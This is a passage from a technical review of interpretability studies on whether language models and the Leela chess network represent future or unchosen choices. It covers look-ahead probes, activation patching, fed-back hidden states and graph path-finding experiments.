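The second method can go wrong when the article is "a". The 0.6B model wrote "a" whatever the noun was, and even in the 14B model, zeroing the noun features barely affected the choice of "a". Yet if the sentence ends in "a biologist", the same rule suggests that the model wrote "a" because "biologist" begins with a consonant, which is false for the 0.6B model. The noun mattered much more for "an" than for "a", but readers can't see that difference in the text.

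An experimenter can separate the text from the earlier state by changing what comes after "is", which leaves the state at "is" unchanged.

| Text after "is" | Noun suggested by the text | Noun represented at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| "an accountant" | accountant | accountant |
| "an", and then generation stops | probably accountant | accountant |
| "an engineer", with "engineer" inserted | engineer | accountant |

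If generation stops after "an", the model can no longer copy the noun from its own answer, but it can still infer "accountant" from the description of someone who handles financial records. It also has to process "an" before it can answer any further question, and it will probably predict "accountant" again there. That prediction comes too late to have caused the choice of article. Naming the right noun therefore isn't enough to show that the model recalls its earlier plan. A better test would replace the "accountant" features at "is" with features for "architect", leave "an" in place, and check whether the model now says it was going to write "architect".

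Inserting "engineer" makes the two kinds of answer differ. A model that relies on the finished sentence would explain "an" by pointing to "engineer", which played no part in the choice, while a model that recalls the earlier state would mention "accountant". But "accountant" is also easy to guess from the description, so a neutral question would make a better test. The inserted noun should also begin with a vowel sound, because a model could object to "an bookkeeper" on grammatical grounds alone.

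Insertions can also change what a model writes next. When Hanna and Ameisen forced the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". When they forced the wrong verb, the smaller models almost always kept the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models kept it much less often, and after "is" they tended to write "1" regardless of the correct answer. So after an insertion, a large model's later states may reflect a revised answer while the earlier state still holds the original one.

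None of these studies asked a model to explain its choice of article, but *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* includes a related test. It gave models invented nouns whose embeddings differed only along the direction that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. Moving a noun along this direction changed the article from "a" to "an" in a translation task, but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the models' answers when they were asked whether the same noun began with a vowel sound. Later positions could read the noun's embedding from the first block on, and the models used this information to choose an article but didn't reliably use it to answer the question.

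## Future moves inside the chess network Leela

Chess is a cleaner test of planning than text. In a puzzle with one winning line, a chess engine can find the moves that should come next, and each move ends on a particular square. Researchers therefore know what a plan would contain and have a good idea of where in the network to look for it.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that combines a transformer with a search program. The transformer rates moves and positions, and the search program uses those ratings to explore possible continuations. The transformer can also play without search by choosing its top-rated move after a single pass. In that mode, one version reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether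 the transformer chooses moves purely by heuristics or represents its own future moves and uses them.

### Squares instead of words

The network they studied has 15 blocks and 109 million parameters. It differs from a language model in several ways.

| | Language model | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| A position is | a token in the text | a square on the board |
| Each position can attend to | itself and earlier positions | all 64 squares |
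| One pass produces | the next token | one move |
| Carried over to the next pass | keys and values | nothing |

Leela scores a move using only the final hidden states of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores future moves on the squares those moves involve.

The reading rule still applies from block to block, so no square can read the final block's output. Here, "later" means a later block, not a later move in the game.

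### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

In one of the study's examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The question is whether the network already represents h4 when it chooses the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning player's moves a probability of 10% or less, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that each puzzle had one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

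These positions are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17%, so the results provide little evidence about how Leela plays in quiet positions.

### The square of the third move

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a second board almost identical to the original but with a different best move. They tried small changes, such as adding a pawn, and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% while barely affecting the small network. Such a change should mainly affect computation that Leela does and the small network doesn't. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the state of one square at one layer with that square's state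 from the altered board.

In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most. In the late layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because it directly determines that move's score. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands became unusually important. Replacing that square's state at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing the state of the most influential of the 61 other squares, chosen separately for each puzzle, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

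The researchers then looked for attention heads that carry this information to the first move's square. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12, counting from 0), stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one with which the first move's landing square attends to the third move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had much less effect.

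Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a future move to the present one, though the computation still runs forward. L12H12 reads what the twelfth block wrote on h4 and copies some of it to g6. The head's own block and the two after it can then use that information.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. The researchers identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads' attention to its landing square from every square except the one the rook had come from. The network could then still represent the move but should have had trouble computing its consequences. The puzzles tested all continued beyond the third move, and in 60% of them the blocking reduced the log odds of the best move by at least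 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

### Reading off the move two turns ahead

The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts where the third move will land. It takes the landing square of the first move and compares that square's hidden state with the state of every other square. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same type of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

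The baseline shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. It is weaker evidence that the network has computed the third move, because a trained network could hold facts about attacks and defences that the probe learns to infer the move from. A trained network that can't solve the puzzles would be a stricter baseline.

In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner says he would be "pretty worried" about claims on how the network works if the probe were the only evidence. Subtracting the probe's direction from the states often hurts performance, but so do other changes of similar size, and the team had no vector that made Leela switch to a different plan. The evidence for such claims therefore comes mainly from the patching and attention results. These results vary a good deal between puzzles, and some of the selected puzzles show no effect.

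### Up to seven moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. "Up to seven moves" is accurate as an outer limit, but the evidence for the third move is much stronger.

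The results depend heavily on the pattern of landing squares. L12H12 matters most when the first two moves share a landing square and the third goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. L12H12 also has a larger role in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in other positions. L12H17 mainly relays information from the third move's square. L12H12 can also relay information from the squares of the fifth and seventh moves, so the network seems to reuse at least this head for moves at different distances in the future.

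Probes also found the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move and suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in these puzzles. Another possible explanation is that suppressing the opponent's best reply gives no reason to change the first move.

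### The line Leela doesn't play

Cruz also looked for unchosen alternatives, using puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move led to its own clear continuation. Only around 600 of about four million puzzles qualified.

Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move, whichever line was patched. Attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information from later moves to earlier ones within each line separately. So the network represents a future move in a line it may not play, and this representation affects how likely it is to play that line.

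It is less clear that the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's probability tends to raise A's, even if the network evaluates each line in isolation. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each pattern reported.

In the interview, Jenner describes an unpublished test that comes closer to a comparison. In a few hand-made puzzles, two different first moves led to checkmate. When the team intervened on one, the network still rated the position as winning, but when they intervened on both, the rating fell by more than the separate effects would suggest. One would expect this if the network registers that either move is enough to win. The team never turned this into a proper experiment.

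Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied alternatives in BT4, a newer Leela network. They replaced its attention and feed-forward steps with sparse features and found the 100 features that most influenced each of its two leading moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by 7%, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. The overlap was 1.6% when BT4 clearly preferred one move and 8.4% when it was undecided. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. Some separation would follow from the design of the output alone, since each move's score comes from its own two squares. Still, the low overlap suggests that the network computes the runner-up separately, not just as a by-product of computing the winner.

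### Look-ahead without search

Jenner and colleagues use "look-ahead" to mean representing particular future moves and using them to choose the current one. Search means following several lines, evaluating where each one leads and comparing the results. Leela's search program does this outside the network. The 2024 study examined a single line per puzzle and didn't test whether the network itself searches. Its results are consistent with a network that starts from an attractive checkmate and finds a move to prepare it, or with one that starts from a promising first move and checks what could follow.

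These measurements do not rule out the possibility that Leela recognises learned patterns instead of calculating. Such a pattern may span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice on g6 that opens the way for a rook on h4. Recognising it would require checking that the rook can reach h4. Damaging the state of h4 would then hurt performance, and a probe could find the rook move, even if the network had not worked through the sequence. Testing Leela on unfamiliar positions should help distinguish the two explanations, because a general procedure would still work there and a stored pattern might not.

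One critic tested this with 1,895 composed chess problems, which tend to look unlike real games. Each had a single winning first move, and the network found it slightly more than half the time. If it did so by calculating ahead, longer checkmates should be harder, and its estimated chance of winning should be high when it finds the right move. But it did better on longer checkmates overall, and its estimated chance of winning was about 40% when it found the right first move and about 30% when it didn't, which gives little sign that it had calculated the mate.

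One of the look-ahead researchers replied that these problems are so hard that the network probably finds many first moves by a lucky guess. The researchers' own filter was meant to exclude such cases, since the small network would usually have found the same move if simple patterns supported it. Jenner and colleagues had also repeated their interventions, measuring the effect on Leela's estimate of its winning chances instead of its move probabilities. The results were similar, so in their puzzles the estimate does depend on the third move's square.

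Both sets of results can be right. The composed problems are good evidence that the network has no reliable, general way to calculate, but they don't undermine the evidence for look-ahead in the positions that Jenner and colleagues selected. An example from Lin and colleagues also counts against systematic search. BT4 could checkmate in one move but gave that move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. A program that checked every legal move one step ahead would have found the mate. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't settle whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". The line between a very flexible pattern and a short calculation may not be sharp.

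### A solution lost in the last block

Leela can find the best line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to the same network to see which move it would choose if it stopped after each block. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

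When a prediction is made after every block, some will be right by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, L12H12 again carried information from it, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solves. Leela had apparently represented the winning line and then chosen a different move.

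The move that replaced the correct one was usually safer. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Training would not have favored the safer move. Leela's network learns to match the results of the search program, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move on average.

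In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead after the final attention step, so the last feed-forward step must have changed the choice. No square can read the result of that step. If the same thing happened in a language model, later positions might be able to read the rejected word from the state one block earlier and the chosen word from the text, but they couldn't read the state in which the chosen word overtook the rejected one. A model asked about its choice could then have better access to the rejected word than to the reason it was rejected.

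### A new board, a new computation

After Leela has moved its knight to g6 and Black has captured it, the network receives the new board but retains nothing it had stored on h4. It may well choose the rook move it represented two moves earlier, but it has to find that move again. The original network also received the previous eight boards as input, but not its hidden states from those turns. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without the old boards, so that they could alter one position without inventing a history for it, and this didn't weaken its play.

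A sequence of moves can therefore look like the execution of a plan even when no plan was stored. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model to mark the best move on a picture of the board. The model chose each move from a new picture, with no memory of the previous one. In one puzzle, it offered its queen instead of capturing a free rook, offered the queen again after the opponent's reply, and then delivered checkmate.

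They also trained a video model to draw several future moves at once, including the opponent's. On identical boards, it found the next move 52.5% of the time when it made a new prediction and 41.2% when it followed the moves it had already drawn. In a game against an opponent, an old plan can be worse than none, which may be one reason discarding the old plan's states hurts Leela's play so little.

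Leela is a poor model for recalling an earlier choice. Within one pass, other squares can read its representation of the third move, and the network uses it. But the representation isn't available on later turns, and the network can't report it in words. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the "rabbit" features on the newline were still in the cache six words later.

### Models trained on lists of moves

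Some chess models are built like language models and predict the next move from the list of moves so far. Each earlier sequence position is then an earlier move, and its keys and values stay in the cache. If such a model planned its thirteenth move while choosing its eleventh, it could in principle read that plan two turns later.

Researchers have mostly studied whether these models track the current board, which the models never see directly. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) summarises earlier work in which simple probes recovered the locations of the pieces and the models also estimated the players' strength. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark for reconstructing the board from the moves. Neither paper describes a search for planned moves, and in the interview Jenner calls planning in move-list models an open question. Finding plans would be difficult partly because researchers can decode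 even the current board only imperfectly.

Even the board that a probe decodes may have little effect on the moves a model predicts. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small GPT-2-style models on chess games and tried to force each one into an illegal move. One of their opponents always chose the legal move that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. If a model relied on that board, this attack should have worked well. Against a standard model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 54% of games, while an opponent playing random legal moves succeeded in 67%. They conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in next-token prediction in most of their models.

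The evidence is indirect, because the researchers changed the moves and not the hidden states. Their probes also read the output of the last layer. Later positions can't read that output, though it can affect the next token. An earlier layer might hold a version of the board that the model does use.

### Feeding the final state back in

In a method called Coconut, the model uses its final hidden state as the next input instead of picking a token and passing on its embedding. In the notation of the reading rule, h(i, L) becomes h(i+1, 0), so later positions have all L blocks in which to read and use the final block's output. Because no token is sampled, the vector could also carry several possible next steps at once.

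Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested whether a chess-playing model uses these vectors. He first trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 positions with written explanations, then replaced the first two sections of each explanation with four silent positions that received fed-back states. He then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on a move's quality only if the move was legal. The share of legal moves on 100 test boards rose from 48% to 61%.

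He then changed what went into the four silent positions, both before and after reinforcement learning. The second model's starting point was 58% in this test because of small differences between runs.

| Input to the four silent positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own final states | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector, averaged over other boards | 48% | 58% |
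| Random vectors of the same length as the average | 48% | 60% |
| None, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| A padding token | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

A fixed vector contains nothing about the board in question, yet it worked as well as the real states, as did random noise. A repeat with 1,000 boards, run only on the model after reinforcement learning, found the same, though removing the positions caused a small but statistically significant drop in performance. Performance probably collapsed with zeros because they were unlike any input in training. If the model had needed the information in the real states, it should also have failed with noise.

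Replacing the inputs doesn't remove all information from the silent positions, because they can still attend to the board description and compute something about it in their own blocks. Removing the positions rules out most of this as an explanation, since performance fell by only 4 points before reinforcement learning and 1 point after. The board description also stays in the prompt, so the model can work out a move from it. The same redundancy made it hard to change the animal in Hanna and Ameisen's stories.

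Kshirsagar concludes that training with silent positions improved the model's weights and didn't give it a scratchpad that it reads. This is well supported for this model, but the model played very weakly. It matched the engine's best move only 9% of the time, about as often as random legal moves would, so its final states may have held little useful information. The recurrent designs that Fan and colleagues and Oncescu and colleagues trained from scratch did benefit from deeper earlier states, which suggests that the outcome depends on whether training encourages the model to use those states.

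The model's written explanations were similarly disconnected from the board. Before reinforcement learning, it often declared checkmate when there was none, and it justified these claims in nearly the same words for unrelated boards. On a scale where identical texts score 1, these justifications had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for its explanations of real moves. The model apparently filled in a memorised template with a piece and a square, which is a poorer basis for an explanation than the hidden states or a careful look at the board.

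## Unchosen paths in graph problems

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, "habit" was an unchosen alternative, but nobody could list every ending the model might have considered. Graph problems avoid this uncertainty. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), and the task is to write a path from a start node to a goal. If researchers build a graph with exactly two correct paths and the model writes one, they know the other is the alternative it didn't choose.

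Suppose the start is node 1, the goal is node 2, and the graph contains three paths.

| Path | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 9, 5, 2 |
| Correct | 1, 3, 7, 2 |
| Decoy | 1, 4, 8, 6 |

The prompt lists the edges in random order, and the model can answer "1 9 5 2" or "1 3 7 2". These two paths share no intermediate nodes, so information about 9 and 5 can't be mistaken for information about 3 and 7. The decoy path, through 4 and 8, is a control. It appears in the prompt and is as long as the others, but it never reaches the goal. If the hidden states contain more information about 3 and 7 than about 4 and 8, the reason can't just be that 3 and 7 are in the prompt.

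### Comparing the unused path with the decoy

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained 12-block transformers from scratch on graphs of this kind, using 16 million examples for each of two tasks. Correct paths have two intermediate nodes in the first task, PF-Short, and four in the second, PF-Long. They renumbered the nodes at random in every graph, so that a node's number is meaningful only within that graph, and added side branches as distractions.

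Some models were trained with the usual next-token loss and others with a multi-token loss, which also scores a prediction of the token after next. Both kinds of model generate one token at a time.

The researchers collected the hidden states at every position of the prompt, from layer 1 to layer L−1. By the reading rule, later positions can read all of these states. For PF-Short, the states contain about 591,000 numbers per graph, far too many to estimate directly how much they reveal about a path. A second network therefore compressed them into a single code. Its encoder maps the states to the nearest of 256 stored vectors, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the states from that vector, so graphs that produce similar states tend to get the same code. Another network of this type gave each PF-Short path one of 512 codes.

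The researchers then counted how often each prompt code occurred with each path code and calculated their mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of graphs with prompt code a and path code b, and the sum runs over all pairs. The result is zero if the prompt code carries no information about the path. It would be higher if, for example, prompt code 17 occurred mostly in graphs with the unused path 3–7. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, estimates from the codes ranked the cases correctly but didn't match the exact amounts, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues only compare the estimates with each other.

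They divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy, using only problems that the model had solved.

| Task | Training loss | Unused path ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF-Short | next-token | 7.60 | 92% |
| PF-Short | multi-token | 6.29 | 88% |
| PF-Long | next-token | 1.45 | 60% |
| PF-Long | multi-token | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, which the researchers call branch awareness. In both tasks, the more accurate model also had the higher ratio, but that is only two comparisons. Neither training loss was consistently better.

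The ratios are lower for PF-Long, perhaps because models lose track of alternatives on longer paths, but the researchers also measured PF-Long differently. They compared the prompt code with one node at a time instead of a whole path and averaged the results. They also used only every third layer and left out comma positions.

### What the ratio measures

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided probes because a powerful probe might itself learn to solve the graph. Their compression network is never given the correct paths, and its training does not reward finding them. This is an advantage, but it makes the ratio harder to interpret.

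The uncompressed states contain the entire edge list, so they determine the decoy just as fully as the unused path, and without compression the ratio would be about 1. The ratio measures how much of each path survives when 591,000 numbers are reduced to one of 256 codes. A code holds at most 8 bits, while identifying two intermediate nodes out of 26 possible numbers takes about 9.3 bits. A high ratio therefore suggests that the difference between paths that reach the goal and paths that don't is prominent in the states, but it doesn't mean that the code contains a complete second answer.

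A simpler cue could account for part of the difference. The researchers never attach side branches to the goal, so in the example node 2 appears only in the edges "5 2" and "7 2". A code that reflected only the goal's neighbours would contain information about 7 and none about 4 or 8, even if the model had never connected 3 to 7. This would also help explain the lower ratio, because one of the two intermediate nodes on a PF-Short path is next to the goal, compared with one of four in PF-Long. In a related test on PF-Short, the prompt code contained more information about the model's choice of the second intermediate node than of the first, and the researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. Adding a decoy connected to the goal but not to the start would help separate these explanations.

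The ratio for the path that the model did write would also help, but the paper doesn't report it. The two correct paths might be equally prominent, because the measured states come just before the choice. The last prompt position produces "1", which begins every answer, and the model chooses between 9 and 3 only at the next position. The measured states may therefore represent both paths as possible, without marking either as rejected.

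The codes also combine several layers, so we can't tell how many blocks a later position would have left after reading the information. The researchers didn't change any states, so their results don't show that the model uses its information about the second path.

### Partial paths that a later position uses

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, did test whether the network uses the information in its hidden states, although their graphs have only one correct path. They trained a six-block transformer to find paths through 16-node trees. At the position that produces the next node, the network works up the tree from the goal one edge per block, so it can cover at most five edges.

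For longer paths, the network also uses other prompt positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, including some commas. Each of these positions climbs the tree from a different node and stores a piece of a path. The last position then joins the pieces that overlap. A probe recovered the stored pieces from the states after block 4 with an F1 score of 93%. Replacing those states with states from another tree barely changed the network's predictions when the goal was within five edges, but made them significantly worse for longer paths.

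So a later position can read stored parts of a path at blocks 5 and 6 and use them. Some of these parts probably lie off the correct path, because the network starts computing them before it has determined which ones are needed. Brinkmann and colleagues didn't test whether the off-path parts have any effect of their own.

The network also identifies the nodes it could move to next. A probe for these nodes had an F1 score of 0% after block 4, 48% after block 5 and 98% after block 6. Block 6 is the last, so later positions can't read its output, where the probe scores highest. The network would have to compute the options again from the edge list at those positions.

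### A preregistered test on Gemma-4-31B

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for unchosen paths in Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model with no special training on graphs. Each prompt describes two actions, A and B, which lead along separate branches to final states with different rewards. The model must answer with the letter of the better action. The unchosen path is therefore a worse option, whereas in the PF tasks it was a second correct answer.

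Sion originally planned to decode the final state of the unchosen branch. But in all 300 pilot graphs, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it without following any path. Sion switched to the second state along the branch, which a decoder would have to pick from six labels.

The probe read the hidden state about halfway up the network at the last prompt token. Later positions can read that state too. Sion fixed the probe and the success criteria in advance, then ran the test once on 293 pairs of graphs. The graphs in each pair have the same best action but differ in the unchosen branch, and the probe had to be right about both graphs.

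It succeeded on 2.0% of the pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from independent guesses. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no hidden states, scored 19.5%. The test included only graphs where Gemma had chosen the better action, so the low score isn't due to Gemma failing the task.

Later checks showed that the probe itself was inadequate. It couldn't identify even the labels that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. It represented each candidate by the fixed embeddings of its arbitrary label. Sion then represented each candidate by the model's hidden state where its label appears in the prompt. This raised the score on pairs to 0.688, but the higher score had another possible explanation.

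### Finding the unchosen path by elimination

Consider a small graph with these two branches:

- A → K → M → … → reward of 9
- B → R → T → … → reward of 4

The model chooses A, and the probe must predict the second state on the other branch. The hidden states at the labels may encode that M and T are both second states. If the hidden state before the answer also encodes that M is on the chosen branch, the probe can predict T correctly every time by eliminating M, even if the hidden state before the answer contains nothing about T.

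Sion built a decoder that uses elimination. It predicts the second state on the chosen branch, then picks the only other candidate. It scored 0.818, higher than the probe's 0.688. The probe may not have used elimination, but its accuracy can't rule that out, and neither could testing it on more graphs of the same kind.

### Matched worlds

To block this shortcut, Sion gave each branch two continuations of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The graphs come in pairs, called matched worlds. In simplified form, a pair looks like this:

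| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen branch | A → K → M → reward | A → K → M → reward |
| Unchosen branch, rewarded | B → R → T → reward | B → R → V → reward |
| Unchosen branch, dead end | B → R → V → dead end | B → R → T → dead end |

The probe now has to identify whether T or V leads to the unchosen reward, and eliminating M leaves both candidates. The two worlds contain the same labels equally often and have the same best action, but the correct answer is T in one and V in the other.

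In the "late" version, T and V appear before the first line that differs between the worlds. Since no position can read later text, the hidden states at T and V must be identical in both worlds, and Sion verified that they were. A decoder that receives only those states and the model's choice has to give the same answer twice, so it can be right in at most one world of each pair and can't score above 0.5. Any higher score requires information from the state before the answer.

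Sion also had to correct the chance level. A probe that guesses independently in each world gets both right 25% of the time, but one that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, in random order, gets both right 50% of the time. Sion therefore measured accuracy on single worlds and compared it with 50%.

The first version of this test was inconclusive because the probe did poorly at reading simple facts about the chosen branch. It passed those checks when given more training data and a better layer.

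| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, out of 12 labels | 0.886 |
| Rewarded continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 |
| Rewarded continuation of the unchosen branch, late version | 0.521 |
| The same, when the changed lines come before the labels | 0.703 |

The result of 0.521 is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.18). The first two rows show that the probe can read comparable information, so this result is less likely than the original one to be due to a probe that is insensitive in general.

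In the last row, the states at T and V can already reflect which one leads to the reward. But a decoder that used only those states scored 0.445, so the probe seems to have also needed the state before the answer. This comparison was not planned in advance, and the simpler decoders might have done better if they had been trained on this version alone.

Sion concludes that the results do not establish whether representations of the unchosen future exist. The 95% interval for the late version runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect is still possible. Sion decided against a confirmatory test because even 600 new families of graphs would have given it only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02.

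Gemma may also not have needed the information the probe tested for. The model can reject B because its reward is lower, without tracking whether T or V leads there. In the earlier graphs, linear probes at the same position recovered the gap between the two rewards with a score of about 0.93. So when the model answers, it may represent how the options compare without holding the unchosen route at that position.

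### Why the two graph studies can both be right

| | Small path-finding models | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | millions of similar graphs | general-purpose |
| Unchosen path | also correct | lower reward |
| States measured | PF-Short: all prompt positions and readable layers together; PF-Long: every third layer, without commas | last prompt position, one layer |
| Measure | mutual information between codes | accuracy of a trained probe |
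| Main control | a decoy path | matched worlds |
| Result | more information than about the decoy | no detectable information in the late version |

The choice of which positions to test may matter most. The network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied stored partial paths at spare positions in the prompt. A code for the whole prompt can reflect such paths, but Sion's late test would miss them unless they also reached the last position. Gemma could have represented the unchosen route at the lines that define it, where a later position could still read it.

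Sion's controls are better at excluding shortcuts, but the small models were more likely to represent unchosen paths, because their training required them to tell useful paths from useless ones. They probably represent the nodes of an unused correct path more strongly than those of a decoy, in states that later positions can read. It is not yet known whether a general-purpose model does the same. A sensible next step would be to apply the matched-worlds test to the small models, to see whether they represent the second path as a whole or just the goal's neighbours.

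### Forking points in written reasoning

Ordinary reasoning also has alternative paths, but researchers have to discover them by sampling. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a method that takes a finished response, replaces each token in turn with other likely tokens, and has the model continue many times from each replacement. The final answers, weighted by the probability of each token, show which outcomes were still possible at that point. In GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes made one final answer much more likely.

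*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to test whether hidden states reflect these possible outcomes. In its main example, Llama-3.2 3B has to compare two sale prices for a book. The correct answer is a 3% profit. The model writes that it will calculate the "loss", and after that word it is very likely to answer "3% loss".

The researchers steered the model towards "3% profit" from different points in the text. This worked fairly well before "loss" and hardly at all afterwards. Over the whole answer, steering tended to work better where "3% profit" was already more likely (a correlation of 0.57, and 0.64 on average over four examples). They infer that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer. The visible text may also contribute, because every position after "loss" can attend to that word and continue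 accordingly.

They also trained linear probes to predict the probabilities of the possible final answers from a single hidden state. To estimate how much can be predicted from the text alone, they trained similar probes on the states of another model, Gemma-2 2B, given the same text. At layer 8, the prediction error was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Gemma's states were therefore enough to get most of the improvement over that baseline. The remaining difference may reflect information specific to Llama's future choices, but Gemma-2 2B is also a smaller model, and its states may simply encode the problems less well. The experiment used only ten examples, and the training and test tokens came from the same answers.

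Later positions can read information present at layer 8 in the remaining 20 of Llama's 28 blocks. The states from before "loss" also stay in the cache after the model has produced that word, so a later position could in principle read from them that "3% profit" had still been possible. Zur and colleagues didn't test whether any position does.

An unchosen word may belong to the same line of reasoning as the chosen one, even where the model was very uncertain about which word came next. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, in which the model sets up a calculation, gets it wrong and repairs it several times before reaching the correct answer. Resampling showed that the outcome was open only in the early part of the text. The researchers' own method, which looks for shifts in the expected outcome, selected ten points, all in the first 26% of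 the text. Of the ten points where the next token was most uncertain, six fell in the later part, where every continuation led to the same answer and only the wording varied.

Even when the outcome is open, the hidden state may contain only a rough forecast of it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well hidden states predict the next eight tokens of a chain of reasoning and found limited foresight, except in tasks with a regular, repetitive structure. The probes in the Llama experiment predict a distribution over a few final answers, but they don't show that the model has worked out the steps leading to each one.

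### Reading an alternative after the choice

None of these studies shows a later position reading an alternative after the model has chosen against it. The graph studies measured hidden states from before the model answered. The alternative lines found in Leela affected its choice of move, but the network doesn't carry its hidden states over to the next turn.

As with Haiku's couplet, asking the model for the alternative isn't a sufficient test, because after writing "1 9 5 2" it can find "1 3 7 2" by searching the edge list again. An experimenter would have to change the middle layers' representation of the second path without changing the text.

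The nearest experiment is about alternative readings of a sentence. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". "The bill" could be what the politician signed or the subject of the next clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was…", which would normally have a comma after "signed". In the small model Pythia-70m, features for both readings were active at the same time. Strengthening one set and switching off the other changed which continuation the model preferred.

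The researchers then gave Gemma-2-2b complete sentences of this kind and asked yes-or-no questions about their meaning. It answered 83% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for another. But the features that had mattered for choosing between the readings barely overlapped with those that mattered for answering (0% and 0.2%), and changing the first set made little difference to the answers. Many of the features behind the answers just promoted "Yes" or "No".

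Gemma-2-2b made little use of its earlier features when a later question concerned the same ambiguity. Someone else had written the sentences, and the model could attend to them again. A model asked about its own unchosen path might behave differently, but in a graph problem it could also attend to the text again.

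## Asking a model why it gave an earlier answer

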